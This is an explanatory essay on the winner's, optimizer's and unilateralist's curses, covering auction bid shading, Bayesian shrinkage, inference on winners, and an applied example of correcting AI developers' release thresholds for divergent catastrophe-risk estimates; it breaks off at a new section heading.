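A naive actor relies on its own estimate, even though that estimate usually matters only if nobody else's is higher. Bidders can make the same mistake, and auction theorists have worked out how to correct it.

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, the engineers who named the winner's curse, argued that a company's estimates can be right on average across all the tracts it bids on but too high on average for the tracts it wins. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) examined this argument with a formal model and found that it holds much more generally.

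Winning is bad news because it means every rival bid less. The more rivals there were, the worse the news. Thaler quotes the engineers' remark that a company may feel fine after beating two or three others, but should feel "Ill" after beating fifty.

### Common values and two versions of the curse

In a common-value auction, such as an oil lease sale, nobody knows what the object is worth when they bid. In his Nobel lecture, Milgrom (2024) credits Wilson with the first model of such an auction, published in 1977. In a private-value auction, each bidder knows exactly what the object is worth to her, as with the family portrait. Most real auctions have elements of both. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, gives the example of an oil painting that a bidder may want both to enjoy and to resell.

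Thaler distinguishes two versions of the winner's curse. In the first, the winner loses money. In the second, milder version, the winner makes a smaller profit than it expected. Suppose a company values a tract at $130 million and the tract turns out to be worth $100 million. If the company paid $110 million, it loses $10 million. If it paid $90 million, it makes $10 million instead of the $40 million it expected.

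Many economic theorists use "winner's curse" in a third sense, which Kagel regrets. They mean the gap between a bidder's raw estimate and the object's average value given that the bidder has won. This gap exists even for a bidder who fully allows for it and loses nothing. Kagel uses the term for the failure to allow for the gap.

### What is the tract worth if you win?

An earlier version of Kagel's survey, Kagel and Levin (2001), contains a simple example. Each company's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between e below the true value and e above it. The highest of n estimates is, on average, n/(n + 1) of the way up this range, which is 2e wide, so on average it exceeds the true value by:

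2e · n/(n + 1) − e = e(n − 1)/(n + 1)

This is 0.6e with four bidders and 0.75e with seven.

A company sees only its own estimate, not the true value. Suppose e is $30 million and the company's estimate is $130 million. If the company knows nothing else, the tract is equally likely to be worth anything from $100 million to $160 million, and the average is $130 million.

Now suppose there are three rivals, and the company wants to know what the tract is worth if its own estimate is the highest. It should give more weight to the true values that make this likely. If the tract is worth $100 million, all three rivals are certain to have estimates below $130 million. If it is worth $130 million, each has an even chance of doing so, and the chance that all three do is one in eight. If it is worth $160 million, none of them can. In general, the weight on a possible value V* is the chance that every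 rival's estimate is below the company's estimate x:

((x − V* + e)/2e)ⁿ⁻¹

The weighted average is x − e(n − 1)/(n + 1), or $112 million, and it falls to $107.5 million with six rivals. This step is called *conditioning on winning*. If the highest estimate wins, a company that always bids more than this average will lose money in the long run.

Winning can be bad news even without rival bidders. Thaler reproduces a puzzle by Samuelson and Bazerman in which a buyer makes an offer for a company. Under its present owners, the company is equally likely to be worth any amount from $0 to $100 a share. The owners know the value but the buyer doesn't, and the company would be worth 50 percent more to the buyer. If the buyer offers $60, the owners will accept only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. In those cases it is worth $30 on average to them and $45 to the buyer, who therefore loses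 an average of $15 a share. Across all possible values, the company is worth an average of $75 to the buyer, but that average includes cases in which the owners would refuse $60. For any accepted offer up to $100, the company is worth on average only three quarters of the price to the buyer, so the buyer should not make an offer.

### How far below the estimate should the bid be?

A company that bids $112 million against three rivals will only break even on average, so it can do better by bidding a little less. It will lose some auctions that it would have won, but those would have earned it almost nothing, and it will make a profit on the rest. Its rivals can reason in the same way. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing its own. The equilibrium bid in this example, according to Kagel and Levin, is:

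x − e + (2e/(n + 1)) · exp(−n(x − L − e)/2e)

Here L is the lowest value a tract could have. The formula holds for estimates more than e from either end of the range of possible values. The last term quickly becomes negligible as the estimate rises, so the company bids about x − e, or $100 million.

The company therefore *shades* its bid by $30 million. With three rivals, $18 million of this corrects for the winner's curse, and the remaining $12 million is the expected profit. Given the company's estimate, the bid equals the lowest value the tract could have, so the winner can't lose money. This wouldn't be true if errors had no upper limit. Milgrom points out that bidders in Wilson's model gather information to the extent that they can profit from it. A company that expected only to break even would have no reason to pay for a geological survey.

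More rivals push the bid in opposite directions. A company facing more competition must bid closer to its estimate of the tract's value, but it must also allow for a larger probable overestimate if it wins. In the example, these effects almost cancel. When the number of bidders rises from four to seven, the correction grows from $18 million to $22.5 million, while the expected profit shrinks from $12 million to $7.5 million. The bid stays at about $100 million, though the small last term in the formula makes it slightly lower with seven bidders than with four. More competition can also lower bids in other sealed-bid auctions, a result James Lee Smith examines in *Non-aggressive bidding behavior and the "winner's curse"*.

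Atlantic's engineers recommended much heavier shading. According to AAPG Explorer, their rule was to bid about 30 percent of the estimated value, depending on the competition and the uncertainty. They assumed that the logarithm of an estimate follows a normal curve. Estimates are then typically wrong by some factor, such as two, rather than by some number of dollars, so a percentage correction makes sense.

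A bidder can also correct too often. Before the company had a single strategy, several of its departments separately tried to prevent overbidding. The geologists lowered their estimated chance of finding oil, the geophysicists reduced the size of the targets, and Campbell took off about another 30 percent. Capen recalled, "[O]ur bids were so low we didn't buy anything."

### Can a rational bidder suffer the curse?

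The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2020), announcing the economics prize for Milgrom and Wilson, said Wilson had shown why rational bidders tend to bid below their best estimates. If they bid far enough below, there should be no curse left. *In search of the winner's curse* (Cox and Isaac, 1984) argued that bidders who use the best strategy available before the auction never suffer the curse if only the winning bid is announced. If all the bids are announced, they don't suffer it on average. The difference presumably comes from what the winner learns afterwards. The losing bids may suggest that the rivals' estimates were unusually low, and the winner may then regret its bid. If it sees only its own bid, it learns nothing it hadn't already allowed for.

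A rational bidder can still drill a dry hole, but Cox and Isaac's result means that such losses are bad luck rather than a predictable consequence of winning. They concluded that if the curse occurs in practice, bidders are not generally using the best strategies. Thaler accepts this logic, so he counts evidence of the curse in real markets as an anomaly for economics.

To use the best strategy, each bidder must know roughly how many rivals there are, how large everyone's errors tend to be, and how the others turn their estimates into bids. Suppose all the companies in the example expect four bidders and subtract only the $18 million needed to break even from their estimates. If seven companies bid, the winner loses $4.5 million on average.

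A rational bidder can avoid losses even if her rivals are irrational. Kagel and Levin note that if everyone else bids above the tract's expected value conditional on winning, a bidder who does the same will also lose money on average. She can instead bid less and let them have the tract.

### The same correction for unilateral action

An actor who can take a risky action alone should likewise ask what the action is worth if its own estimate decides whether the action happens. Its choice matters only if everyone else holds back, since otherwise someone else will act anyway, so it should assume that they all do. Bostrom and colleagues recommend this by analogy with bid shading.

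The formula in their working paper needs a correction, however. It calculates the chance that an actor has the highest estimate by averaging over every estimate the actor might have had. That chance is 1/n whatever the true value is, because the actors are all alike, so having the highest estimate would reveal nothing. As in the auction, the actor has to hold its own estimate x fixed. The weight on each possible true value is then:

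(prior probability of V*) × f(x − V*) × F(x − V*)ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor, the *prior*, describes how likely each possible true value is before anyone makes an estimate. The second is the density of the actor's own error, and the third is the chance that all the other estimates are lower than the actor's.

What an actor can infer from the others' silence depends on how they decide. The post *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows how this can make her reasoning circular. Take one of the fifteen researchers whose impressions of a paper are right 75 percent of the time. She has a good impression, but nobody else has published. If the others are naive, all fourteen must have bad impressions, and the chance that the paper is good is less than one in a million, so she stays silent. But if everyone reasons this way, they will all stay silent whatever their impressions, and she can infer nothing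 from their silence. She should then trust her own impression and publish, and so should everyone else. But if everyone does that, the others' silence again means that they have bad impressions, and she should stay silent.

When estimates are numbers, the problem can be resolved with a common threshold, T. Everyone acts only if their own estimate is above T, so anyone who doesn't act had an estimate below it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when true values and errors each follow a normal curve with mean zero and standard deviation one. Raising everyone's threshold slightly changes the outcome only if the highest estimate is just above T. At the best threshold, an action whose highest estimate equals T must therefore be worth zero on average.

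If only one actor can act, an estimate of T gives an expected true value of T/2, because the prior has a mean of zero and is as precise as the estimate. T/2 is positive whenever T is, so the actor should act on any positive estimate.

With two actors, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Someone who could see both estimates would expect a true value of (x₁ + x₂)/3. The prior counts as a third estimate, of zero.
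2. Suppose one actor's estimate is exactly T and the other's is somewhere below it. For the action to be worth zero on average, the other estimate must average −T.
3. Given the first actor's estimate, the true value has a mean of T/2 and a variance of ½. The other actor's error adds a variance of 1. The other estimate therefore has a mean of T/2 and a standard deviation of √1.5, or about 1.22.
4. The part of a normal curve below a cut-off has an average equal to the mean minus the standard deviation times f(z)/F(z). Here f and F are the density and distribution of a standard normal curve, and z is how many standard deviations the cut-off is above the mean. In this case z is (T/2)/1.22, or 0.41T.
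5. Setting T/2 − 1.22 · f(z)/F(z) equal to −T gives T = 0.82 · f(0.41T)/F(0.41T).

Putting T = 0 into the right-hand side gives 0.65. Putting that back in gives 0.52, then 0.55, and the answer settles at 0.54.

For larger groups, a computer can find the threshold. The table compares this threshold with the expected highest error and shows how it changes the chance that somebody acts.

| Number of actors | Best threshold | Expected highest error | Harmful action (V* = −1), naive actors | Harmful action (V* = −1), best threshold | Good action (V* = +1), best threshold |
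|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 29% | 12% | 90% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 50% | 9% | 94% |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 58% | 8% | 95% |
| 10 | 1.51 | 1.54 | 82% | 6% | 97% |
| 20 | 1.84 | 1.87 | 97% | 4% | 99% |
| 100 | 2.49 | 2.51 | over 99.9% | 2% | 99.9% |

The best threshold is almost the same as the expected highest error. If the actors knew nothing in advance about the true value, the two would be equal, and each actor would subtract the expected overestimate from its own estimate. The oil company makes the same correction when it subtracts $18 million.

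With the best threshold, additional actors make mistakes less likely. The fifteen researchers did not have this advantage, because an impression that is only "good" or "bad" can never be strong evidence. A numerical estimate can be favourable enough to outweigh the fact that no one else has acted.

Suppose five developers consider many possible publications. The publications' true values and the developers' errors both vary around zero with a standard deviation of $10 billion. If the developers are naive, the average gain per decision is $2.1 billion, less than the $2.8 billion it would be if only one of them could publish. If each publishes only when its estimate is above $11.3 billion, the average gain is $3.3 billion. With perfect knowledge, it would be $4.0 billion.

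Armstrong proved in 2012 that when identical actors want the same outcome and can't communicate, no single actor has a reason to abandon the best common strategy. A small change by one of n actors has 1/n of the effect of the same change by all of them. If the common strategy is the best, a change by everyone can't help, so neither can a change by one. Armstrong adds that the group might do even better if its members could take different roles.

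### Where bidding and acting alone differ

A bidder pays a price that depends on its own and its rivals' bids, and it lowers its bid partly to make a profit. A unilateral actor in this model pays no price and wants the same outcome as everyone else, so it should correct only for the selection effect. In the auction with four bidders, that correction accounted for $18 million of the $30 million reduction.

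Bidders can also protect themselves from others' mistakes better than unilateral actors can. A careful bidder can let a naive rival win and overpay, but a careful nation can't stop a naive one from releasing aerosols. If four of five actors use the threshold of 1.13 and the fifth is naive, the chance that someone takes an action with V* = −1 is 21 percent, up from 8 percent when all five use the threshold.

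The careful actors would also have to change their threshold. With two actors, if one is naive, the other should act only on an estimate above 0.84 instead of 0.54, because a naive actor's silence means its estimate was below zero. Shared errors lower the threshold. If both actors always made the same estimate, silence would add no information, and the best threshold would be zero again.

Bostrom and colleagues conclude that this calculation may typically be infeasible in practice. People have limited computing power and only approximate the model's ideal reasoners, and the value of a real action is seldom a single number that they can easily compare with others. The working paper adds that real actors probably start from different priors, share some of their information and don't know how many others there are.

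In the model, though, a rough threshold is nearly as good as an exact one. If the five developers all chose $8 billion, or all chose $15 billion, their average gain would still be about $3.2 billion. They need a reasonable idea of how many of them there are and how large their errors tend to be. Those may be hard to know for a new technology, but an actor that makes no correction is in effect assuming that no one else could act.

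The correction applies only if the actor's estimate is decisive. In his 2016 response, Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects. Many other researchers are running similar searches, so the most optimistic of them might well be mistaken. Armstrong thinks the researcher should almost certainly pass the molecule on anyway, because later stages of drug development exist to find such dangers.

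## Why does the best-looking option tend to disappoint?

A planner who chooses among several projects can make the same mistake as a bidder, even though she has no rivals to outbid and nobody can act before she does. This is because she relies on the highest of several estimates. Smith and Winkler proved that if every estimate is unbiased and she picks the project with the highest one, that estimate will on average be at least as high as the project's true value.

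The proof, which Ben-Haim reproduces, compares the chosen project with the one that is truly best:

1. The chosen project's estimate is at least as high as the best project's estimate, since otherwise she would not have chosen it.
2. The chosen project's true value is no higher than the best project's true value.
3. The chosen project's estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best project.
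4. Which project is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates, so the error in that project's estimate averages zero. The chosen project's error must therefore average zero or more.

Her average surprise is zero only if she is certain to choose the best project or one equally good. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) points out that if there is any chance of a wrong choice, her surprises will be unpleasant on average. The proof works for error distributions of any shape, whether or not the errors are independent or equally large.

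### How much disappointment?

Smith and Winkler illustrated the theorem with three projects whose true values are evenly spaced. The errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of one. When the true values are −1, 0 and +1, the expected disappointment is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). The 2006 paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant named Tim Nieman noticed.

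In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) use an identity to split the planner's disappointment into two parts. One part is the amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the value of the best project. The other is *regret*, the value she loses by choosing a project that isn't the best. With a gap of one, the first part averages 0.22, the same as the misprinted figure, and regret averages 0.32. The other misprinted figures also match the first part closely, so the original simulation seems to have left out regret.

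| Gap between projects | Chance of choosing the best | Expected disappointment | Part due to regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

Disappointment is greatest when the projects are equally good, but then she loses nothing by choosing one rather than another. Regret is greatest when the projects differ moderately in value, because she then picks a worse one fairly often and loses a fair amount when she does.

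### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior for the true values of such projects. titotal (2026), in *The best cause will disappoint you*, works through an example. (The name is a pseudonym.) A charity evaluator estimates how many lives various programmes would save per million dollars. The true figures follow a normal curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 100, and the errors have a standard deviation of 50. The evaluator multiplies each estimate by a weight:

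weight = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²)

Here the weight is 10,000/12,500, or 0.8, because real differences between the programmes account for 80 percent of the variance in the estimates and error accounts for the rest. An estimate of 250 lives therefore becomes 200. If the prior mean were not zero, the evaluator would add 0.2 times that mean. This adjustment is called *shrinkage* because it pulls every estimate towards the prior mean.

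If the errors have a standard deviation of 200, the weight falls to 0.2, and the same estimate of 250 becomes 50. The weight depends on the ratio between the spread of the errors and the spread of the true effects, so a type of programme with twice the spread in both gets the same weight.

With thirty programmes and an error spread of 50, the highest estimate averages about 228 lives, but the programme it belongs to saves about 183. Multiplying 228 by 0.8 gives about 183, so the correction removes the whole overestimate.

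Revising the estimates with Bayes' rule makes the evaluator's disappointment average zero whenever the prior and the error spread are right. In every case where she sees the same thirty estimates, she chooses the same programme. Across those cases, the programme's average true value equals its revised estimate, because Bayes' rule defines the revised estimate as that average. Her disappointment therefore averages zero for this set of estimates. The same is true of every other possible set, so it averages zero overall. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* adds that her choices also improve. For each set of estimates, she picks the programme with the highest average true value, and no other rule based on the same estimates can do better on average.

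Picking the option with the highest estimate introduces a bias if the estimates are raw, but not if they have been revised. Smith and Winkler explain that a revised estimate is right on average *for a given set of estimates*, which the planner knows when she chooses, whereas a raw estimate is right on average *for a given true value*, which she doesn't know. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quoted this explanation after another objected that the adjustment produces a new set of estimates with the same problem.

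If the prior is extremely wide, the weight is almost one and shrinkage barely changes the estimates. The disappointment still vanishes if the true values really are that spread out, because the best programme is then usually so far ahead that errors don't change which one looks best. But if the evaluator assumes a spread of 200 when it is really 100, she uses a weight of 0.94 instead of 0.8, and her forecast for the top programme is about 215 lives, still 32 too high.

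### When is the choice itself wrong?

If the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, shrinkage multiplies them by the same weight and leaves their order unchanged, so skipping it makes the forecast wrong but doesn't change the choice. The wrong forecast can still affect an earlier decision, as in the decision trees that *The optimizer's curse* describes. Suppose a company is considering a research programme that will give it a choice between two products in each of several possible markets. If it assumes it will get the higher estimated profit in every market, it will overvalue the programme, even though each later choice is sensible.

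A bad forecast also matters when the planner can reject all the options. If she has an alternative that would certainly save 200 lives, she should choose it over a programme whose estimate shrinks from 228 lives to 183.

When some estimates are noisier than others, the highest can be the wrong choice even if the planner must choose something. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. The first is labelled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine could each be off by up to 19 coins in either direction. The highest of those labels is 60, so that box looks like the best choice, but each of the nine contains 45 coins.

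In titotal's simulations, an evaluator chooses among fifteen "grounded" programmes with an error spread of 50 and fifteen "speculative" ones with an error spread of 200. Both types have the same distribution of true effects. The highest speculative estimate averages about 388 lives, but the programme behind it saves about 78. The highest grounded estimate averages about 194, and its programme saves about 155. An evaluator who picks the highest raw estimate chooses a speculative programme 93 percent of the time, and is right about which type to prefer only about 30 percent of the time. Ignoring the speculative programmes would save nearly twice as many lives. With shrinkage, the evaluator chooses a grounded programme 90 percent of the time and is right about the type about 75 percent of the time.

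Noise also makes it harder to find good programmes, even if it affects all of them equally. In this artificial model, the programme with the highest estimate saves 181 lives per million dollars when all thirty have an error spread of 50, but 85 when they all have an error spread of 200. A donor with $100 million could spend up to $53 million on reducing the error spread from 200 to 50 and still save as many lives with the rest as the full $100 million would have saved at the higher spread.

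The evaluator may not know which estimates are noisy. *Top Performers Are Not the Most Impressive When Extreme Performance Indicates Unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) shows that if reliability varies enough, the top performer may predictably be the wrong choice. The same can happen in titotal's mixture if programmes aren't labelled "grounded" or "speculative". A programme estimated to save 225 lives saves 86 on average, while one estimated to save 350 saves 80. The higher estimate is less promising because it is 95 percent likely to belong to a speculative programme, compared with 70 percent for the lower one. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) describes a related paradox, in which the average skill of those who survive selection rises at first but eventually falls.

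### What if nobody knows the prior?

Shrinkage requires knowing the spread of the true values and the spread of the errors, and the evaluator observes neither. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) argues that this makes the remedy unworkable for most charitable decisions. It was written by someone who had worked for over two years at GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar. According to the essay, Smith and Winkler's method may be excellent for an organisation with plenty of past estimates and precise measurements of outcomes. But few charitable programmes have such records, and for new causes nobody has had the chance to collect them.

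The essay borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with a simple-looking solution that depends on something we don't have. One could make up a prior by treating all outcomes as equally likely, but "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution". One could also rely on intuition, as GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky proposed, but the essay questions whether intuitions correspond to precise distributions. When its author estimates the chance that anyone will develop a computer emulation of a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and compromises on one in 1,000. He recommends testing models where possible and favouring options that look good under several models.

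Those are sensible precautions, but they don't remove the selection effect. The number of models that favour an option is a noisy score, so the option with the highest score will tend to be worse than it looks. Replacing calculations with gut feelings would add another source of error, as titotal notes. Someone who refuses to choose a prior and uses the raw estimate is in effect giving that estimate a weight of one. That is right only if the estimate has no error or the true values have an unlimited spread, and either assumption is harder to defend than a rough guess at the prior.

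A rough guess at the error spread can be enough to improve the choice. In titotal's mixture, the top grounded programme has a revised estimate of about 155 lives on average. The top speculative one falls below that if its weight is less than 0.4, which happens when the evaluator assumes an error spread of more than about 122. The true spread is 200, so she could underestimate it by a third and still usually make the right choice. If she guessed 100, she would usually choose the speculative programme.

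Sometimes an evaluator can work out the spread of the true values from the data. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 112 and sampling error is known to have a standard deviation of 50, the true values must have a standard deviation of about 100, because the two variances add up to the variance of the estimates. Statisticians call this approach *empirical Bayes*. Berman and colleagues warn that it is unreliable with only a few options, and that it can pull down the estimate for an option that is far better than the rest. It also can't detect errors caused by a mistaken assumption rather than by sampling. Mudd (2025) and four co-authors propose a version for online experiments that adjusts the shrinkage separately for each experiment, to make the results less sensitive to the choice of prior.

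GiveWell instead deals with the curse mostly by adjusting key inputs sceptically, though not always consistently, according to its *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. For instance, the case for treating children for parasitic worms rests largely on follow-ups to one experiment, which found large gains in income years later. According to titotal, GiveWell multiplies that effect by 0.13. Adding a full correction for the optimizer's curse would then count some of the same doubt twice.

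However, titotal suspects that adjusting each programme in isolation still favours the more uncertain ones. *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification* argues for estimating the uncertainty of every parameter, which would make it possible to shrink the final estimates explicitly. Both approaches require judgement. GiveWell applies it to the inputs, where specialists can debate a particular study, but an explicit weight on the final estimate makes it easier to see whether two programmes with very different evidence are getting the same treatment.

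### Corrections that don't need a prior

The simplest alternative is to use different data for choosing and for forecasting. If the planner has two independent studies of every project, she can pick the project with the highest estimate in the first study and use the second study's estimate as her forecast. The second study's errors did not affect the choice, so the forecast is unbiased, but she chooses with only part of her evidence.

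*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* explains that this is why people should select a machine-learning model with one set of data and test it with another. The same problem arises in Q-learning, in which a program learns from experience how valuable its possible actions are. The program updates each value using the highest estimated value among the next possible actions, and that estimate tends to be too high. Van Hasselt's Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates and uses one to choose the next action and the other to value it.

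A more elaborate correction uses all the data for both purposes. In the 1980s, researchers tested a job-training programme called JOBSTART in thirteen American cities. It had little effect in twelve of them, but in San Jose participants earned about $6,500 a year more than similar people outside the programme (Dizikes, 2024, *MIT Economists Reveal How To Outsmart the Winner's Curse*). The Department of Labor then tried the programme in twelve other cities, without the same success.

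Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024), in *Inference on Winners*, developed estimates for such cases that are equally likely to be too high or too low. If San Jose has the highest estimate, the possible values of that estimate follow a normal curve with everything below the runner-up's estimate cut off. They estimate San Jose's true value as the one that would put half of the remaining curve's probability below the observed estimate and half above it.

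The correction shrinks as the winner's lead grows. Suppose the errors are independent and have the same standard deviation. If the winner leads by 2 standard deviations, the method lowers its estimate by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the lead is 1, the correction is 0.31. If the lead is 0.5, the correction is 1.07, which puts the winner's corrected estimate below the runner-up's raw one. If the lead is 0.1, the correction is almost 7.

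Such enormous corrections are of little practical use, so Andrews and colleagues also offer a "hybrid" method. It starts with a range for every option, wide enough that the ranges are very likely to all contain the true values, and keeps the winner's corrected estimate within its range. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) points out that this method still relies on normal errors whose variances and correlations are known or can be estimated.

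Andrews and colleagues applied their methods to JOBSTART and found that chance alone probably didn't explain the San Jose result. The programme or its setting may have been different there. A disappointing repeat is therefore not proof of the optimizer's curse. They also examined programmes that help families move to neighbourhoods where children tend to do better. The simple estimate was that moving would raise the children's adult income by 12.25 percentage points. The hybrid estimate was 10.27, about a sixth lower, which still leaves a strong case for the programmes.

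Estimates for options at the bottom of a ranking tend to be too low instead, as Andrews, Bowen and colleagues (2022) note in *Inference for Losers*. A planner who looks only at her disappointing choices will miss the rejected projects that were better than they seemed.

No single correction is best for every purpose. Berman and colleagues compared several methods in simulated experiments with two treatments. When the treatments were similar, splitting the data, then swapping the two halves and averaging the results, gave the most accurate forecasts on average. When one treatment was much better, the uncorrected estimate was the most accurate. The uncorrected averages were best throughout for choosing between the treatments, because they use all the data and their ranking needs no correction when the noise is equal. A correction can even do harm if it makes an estimate so variable that a manager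 can no longer tell whether a new treatment beats the existing one.

### The three curses compared

The optimizer's curse can make the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose five laboratories each assess the same harmful experiment, with a true value one standard deviation below zero. The chance that at least one naive laboratory goes ahead is 58 percent. Now suppose each laboratory considers ten different experiments, all equally harmful, and runs the most promising one if its estimate is above zero. If all the errors are independent, any of fifty estimates could be above zero, and the chance that at least one experiment goes ahead is over 99.9 percent. Each laboratory would have to correct both for picking the highest of its own estimates and for the other laboratories.

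| | Winner's curse | Optimizer's curse | Unilateralist's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimators | Several bidders | One is enough | Several actors |
| Number of options | One object | Several | One action, to take or leave |
| What is selected | The highest bid, usually from the bidder with the highest estimate | The option with the highest estimate | Action, if even the highest estimate alone is above zero |
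| Who bears the loss | The winning bidder | The planner and anyone relying on her forecast | Everyone the action affects |
| What goes wrong | The bid is too high, because the bidder trusts its estimate | With equal noise and the same prior, only the forecast, unless rejecting every option is possible; with unequal noise, often the choice too | The decision to act |

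## What changes when estimates of catastrophe differ by factors of ten?

The errors so far have been amounts, such as $10 billion or 50 lives, and have nearly always followed a normal curve. Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe are more naturally compared by ratio than by subtraction. Some experts put the chance at 10 percent and others at 0.1 percent, a hundredfold difference.

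### How far apart are the estimates?

In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that their median answer was 5 percent and their mean 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

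The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives newer estimates from a panel of experts surveyed in May and June 2026. They estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10 percent of all people die within five years. If AI progresses slowly, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the medians are 1 percent and 10 percent. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, but these are medians for different scenarios and dates, so they don't measure how much the experts disagree.

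An older project, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, involved 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. Long discussions did little to bring their estimates closer.

### What the spread says about error

Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions rather than from error. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include less complete disasters. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three estimates from researchers who work or have worked at leading AI companies. Evan Hubinger gave more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade, Geoffrey Irving about 50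 percent with no stated deadline, and Marcus Williams reportedly 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. We can't tell from these numbers how much the three disagree.

Estimates of catastrophe can differ as much because of definitions as because of opinions. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On average, the experts gave a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. That is more than twenty times even the Forecasting Research Institute's figure for 2030 under rapid progress. But Saeri and colleagues counted a million deaths or $100 billion in damage as a catastrophe, a far lower threshold than the death of a tenth of humanity.

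When people do answer the same question, the spread of their estimates puts a lower limit on the largest error. If one group says 20 percent and another says 0.12 percent, their estimates differ by a factor of about 167. Whatever the right answer is, at least one group must be wrong by a factor of about 13 or more, since 13 times 13 is about 167.

The spread between estimates puts no upper limit on their error, because mistakes that everyone shares don't widen it. If errors have a correlation of 0.5, a spread of one factor of ten between estimators implies a typical error of 1.4 factors of ten, or about 26-fold. Kauk also asked 241 language models the survey question, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran only from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. The answers are probably similar because the models were trained on similar texts, including the published surveys, so the similarity is poor evidence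 that the answers are right.

Human experts may share errors too. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group sees AI as a controllable tool, and the other sees it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The least worried experts also tended to be the least familiar with the ideas behind the worry. This suggests much of the disagreement comes from a few basic assumptions rather than many small, unrelated mistakes. Five developers from the same cluster would have highly correlated errors, and adding one from the other cluster could change the outcome. But only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, so the clusters may be more or less distinct among experts in general.

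The experts don't claim much precision. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), about half of the variation in forecasts about AI came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### A worked example

Suppose five developers are each deciding whether to release a similar system. The benefits justify release only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 1 percent, and the true chance is 10 percent. As with the true value V*, "true" here means the figure an unlimited analysis would reach. Each developer's estimate is the true chance multiplied by a random factor. The base-10 logarithm of that factor follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, which corresponds to a factor of ten.

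In logarithms to base ten, 10 percent is −1 and 1 percent is −2, so a developer goes ahead if its estimate is too optimistic by more than one standard deviation. The probability of this is 15.9 percent for each developer and 57.8 percent for at least one of the five, the same as for V* = −1 in the earlier model. The lowest of five errors averages −1.16, so the lowest estimate is typically about −2.16 on this scale, or 0.7 percent. It is typically about 0.3 percent with ten developers and 0.03 percent with a hundred.

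The most optimistic of the five developers typically understates the risk about 15-fold. To correct for this, each developer would multiply its own estimate by 15, so it would release the system only if its original estimate was below about 0.07 percent instead of 1 percent. The chance that at least one of them releases it would then be about 7 percent.

In the example, an error of more than one standard deviation on the pessimistic side would put a developer's estimate above 100 percent, which is impossible for a probability. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, avoids this problem in a model of fallible judges by applying errors to the odds. A chance of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying the odds by any factor still gives a probability below 100 percent. If the developers' errors have a standard deviation of one factor of ten in the odds, each goes ahead 14.9 percent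 of the time and at least one does 55 percent of the time. For small probabilities, applying errors to the odds is nearly the same as applying them to the probability.

A standard deviation of a factor of ten is realistic, at least for the upper half of the 2023 survey. The median answer, 5 percent, is odds of 1 to 19. The 95th percentile, 70 percent, is odds of 7 to 3, which is 44 times higher. Under a normal curve, the 95th percentile is 1.65 standard deviations above the median, and 44 is ten to the power 1.65, so the upper half is about as spread out as the example assumes. Part of that spread presumably comes from different readings of the question. The lower half can't be measured this way because some researchers answered 0 percent, and repeatedly dividing the odds by ten never gives zero. Anyone who really believed the risk was zero would go ahead whatever the limit was.

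Large multiplicative errors can let very bad actions go ahead. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 50 percent, fifty times the limit, at least one of the five developers still goes ahead 11 percent of the time, because the limit is only two standard deviations below the true value when both are measured in odds.

### Unbiased in logarithms, biased in probabilities

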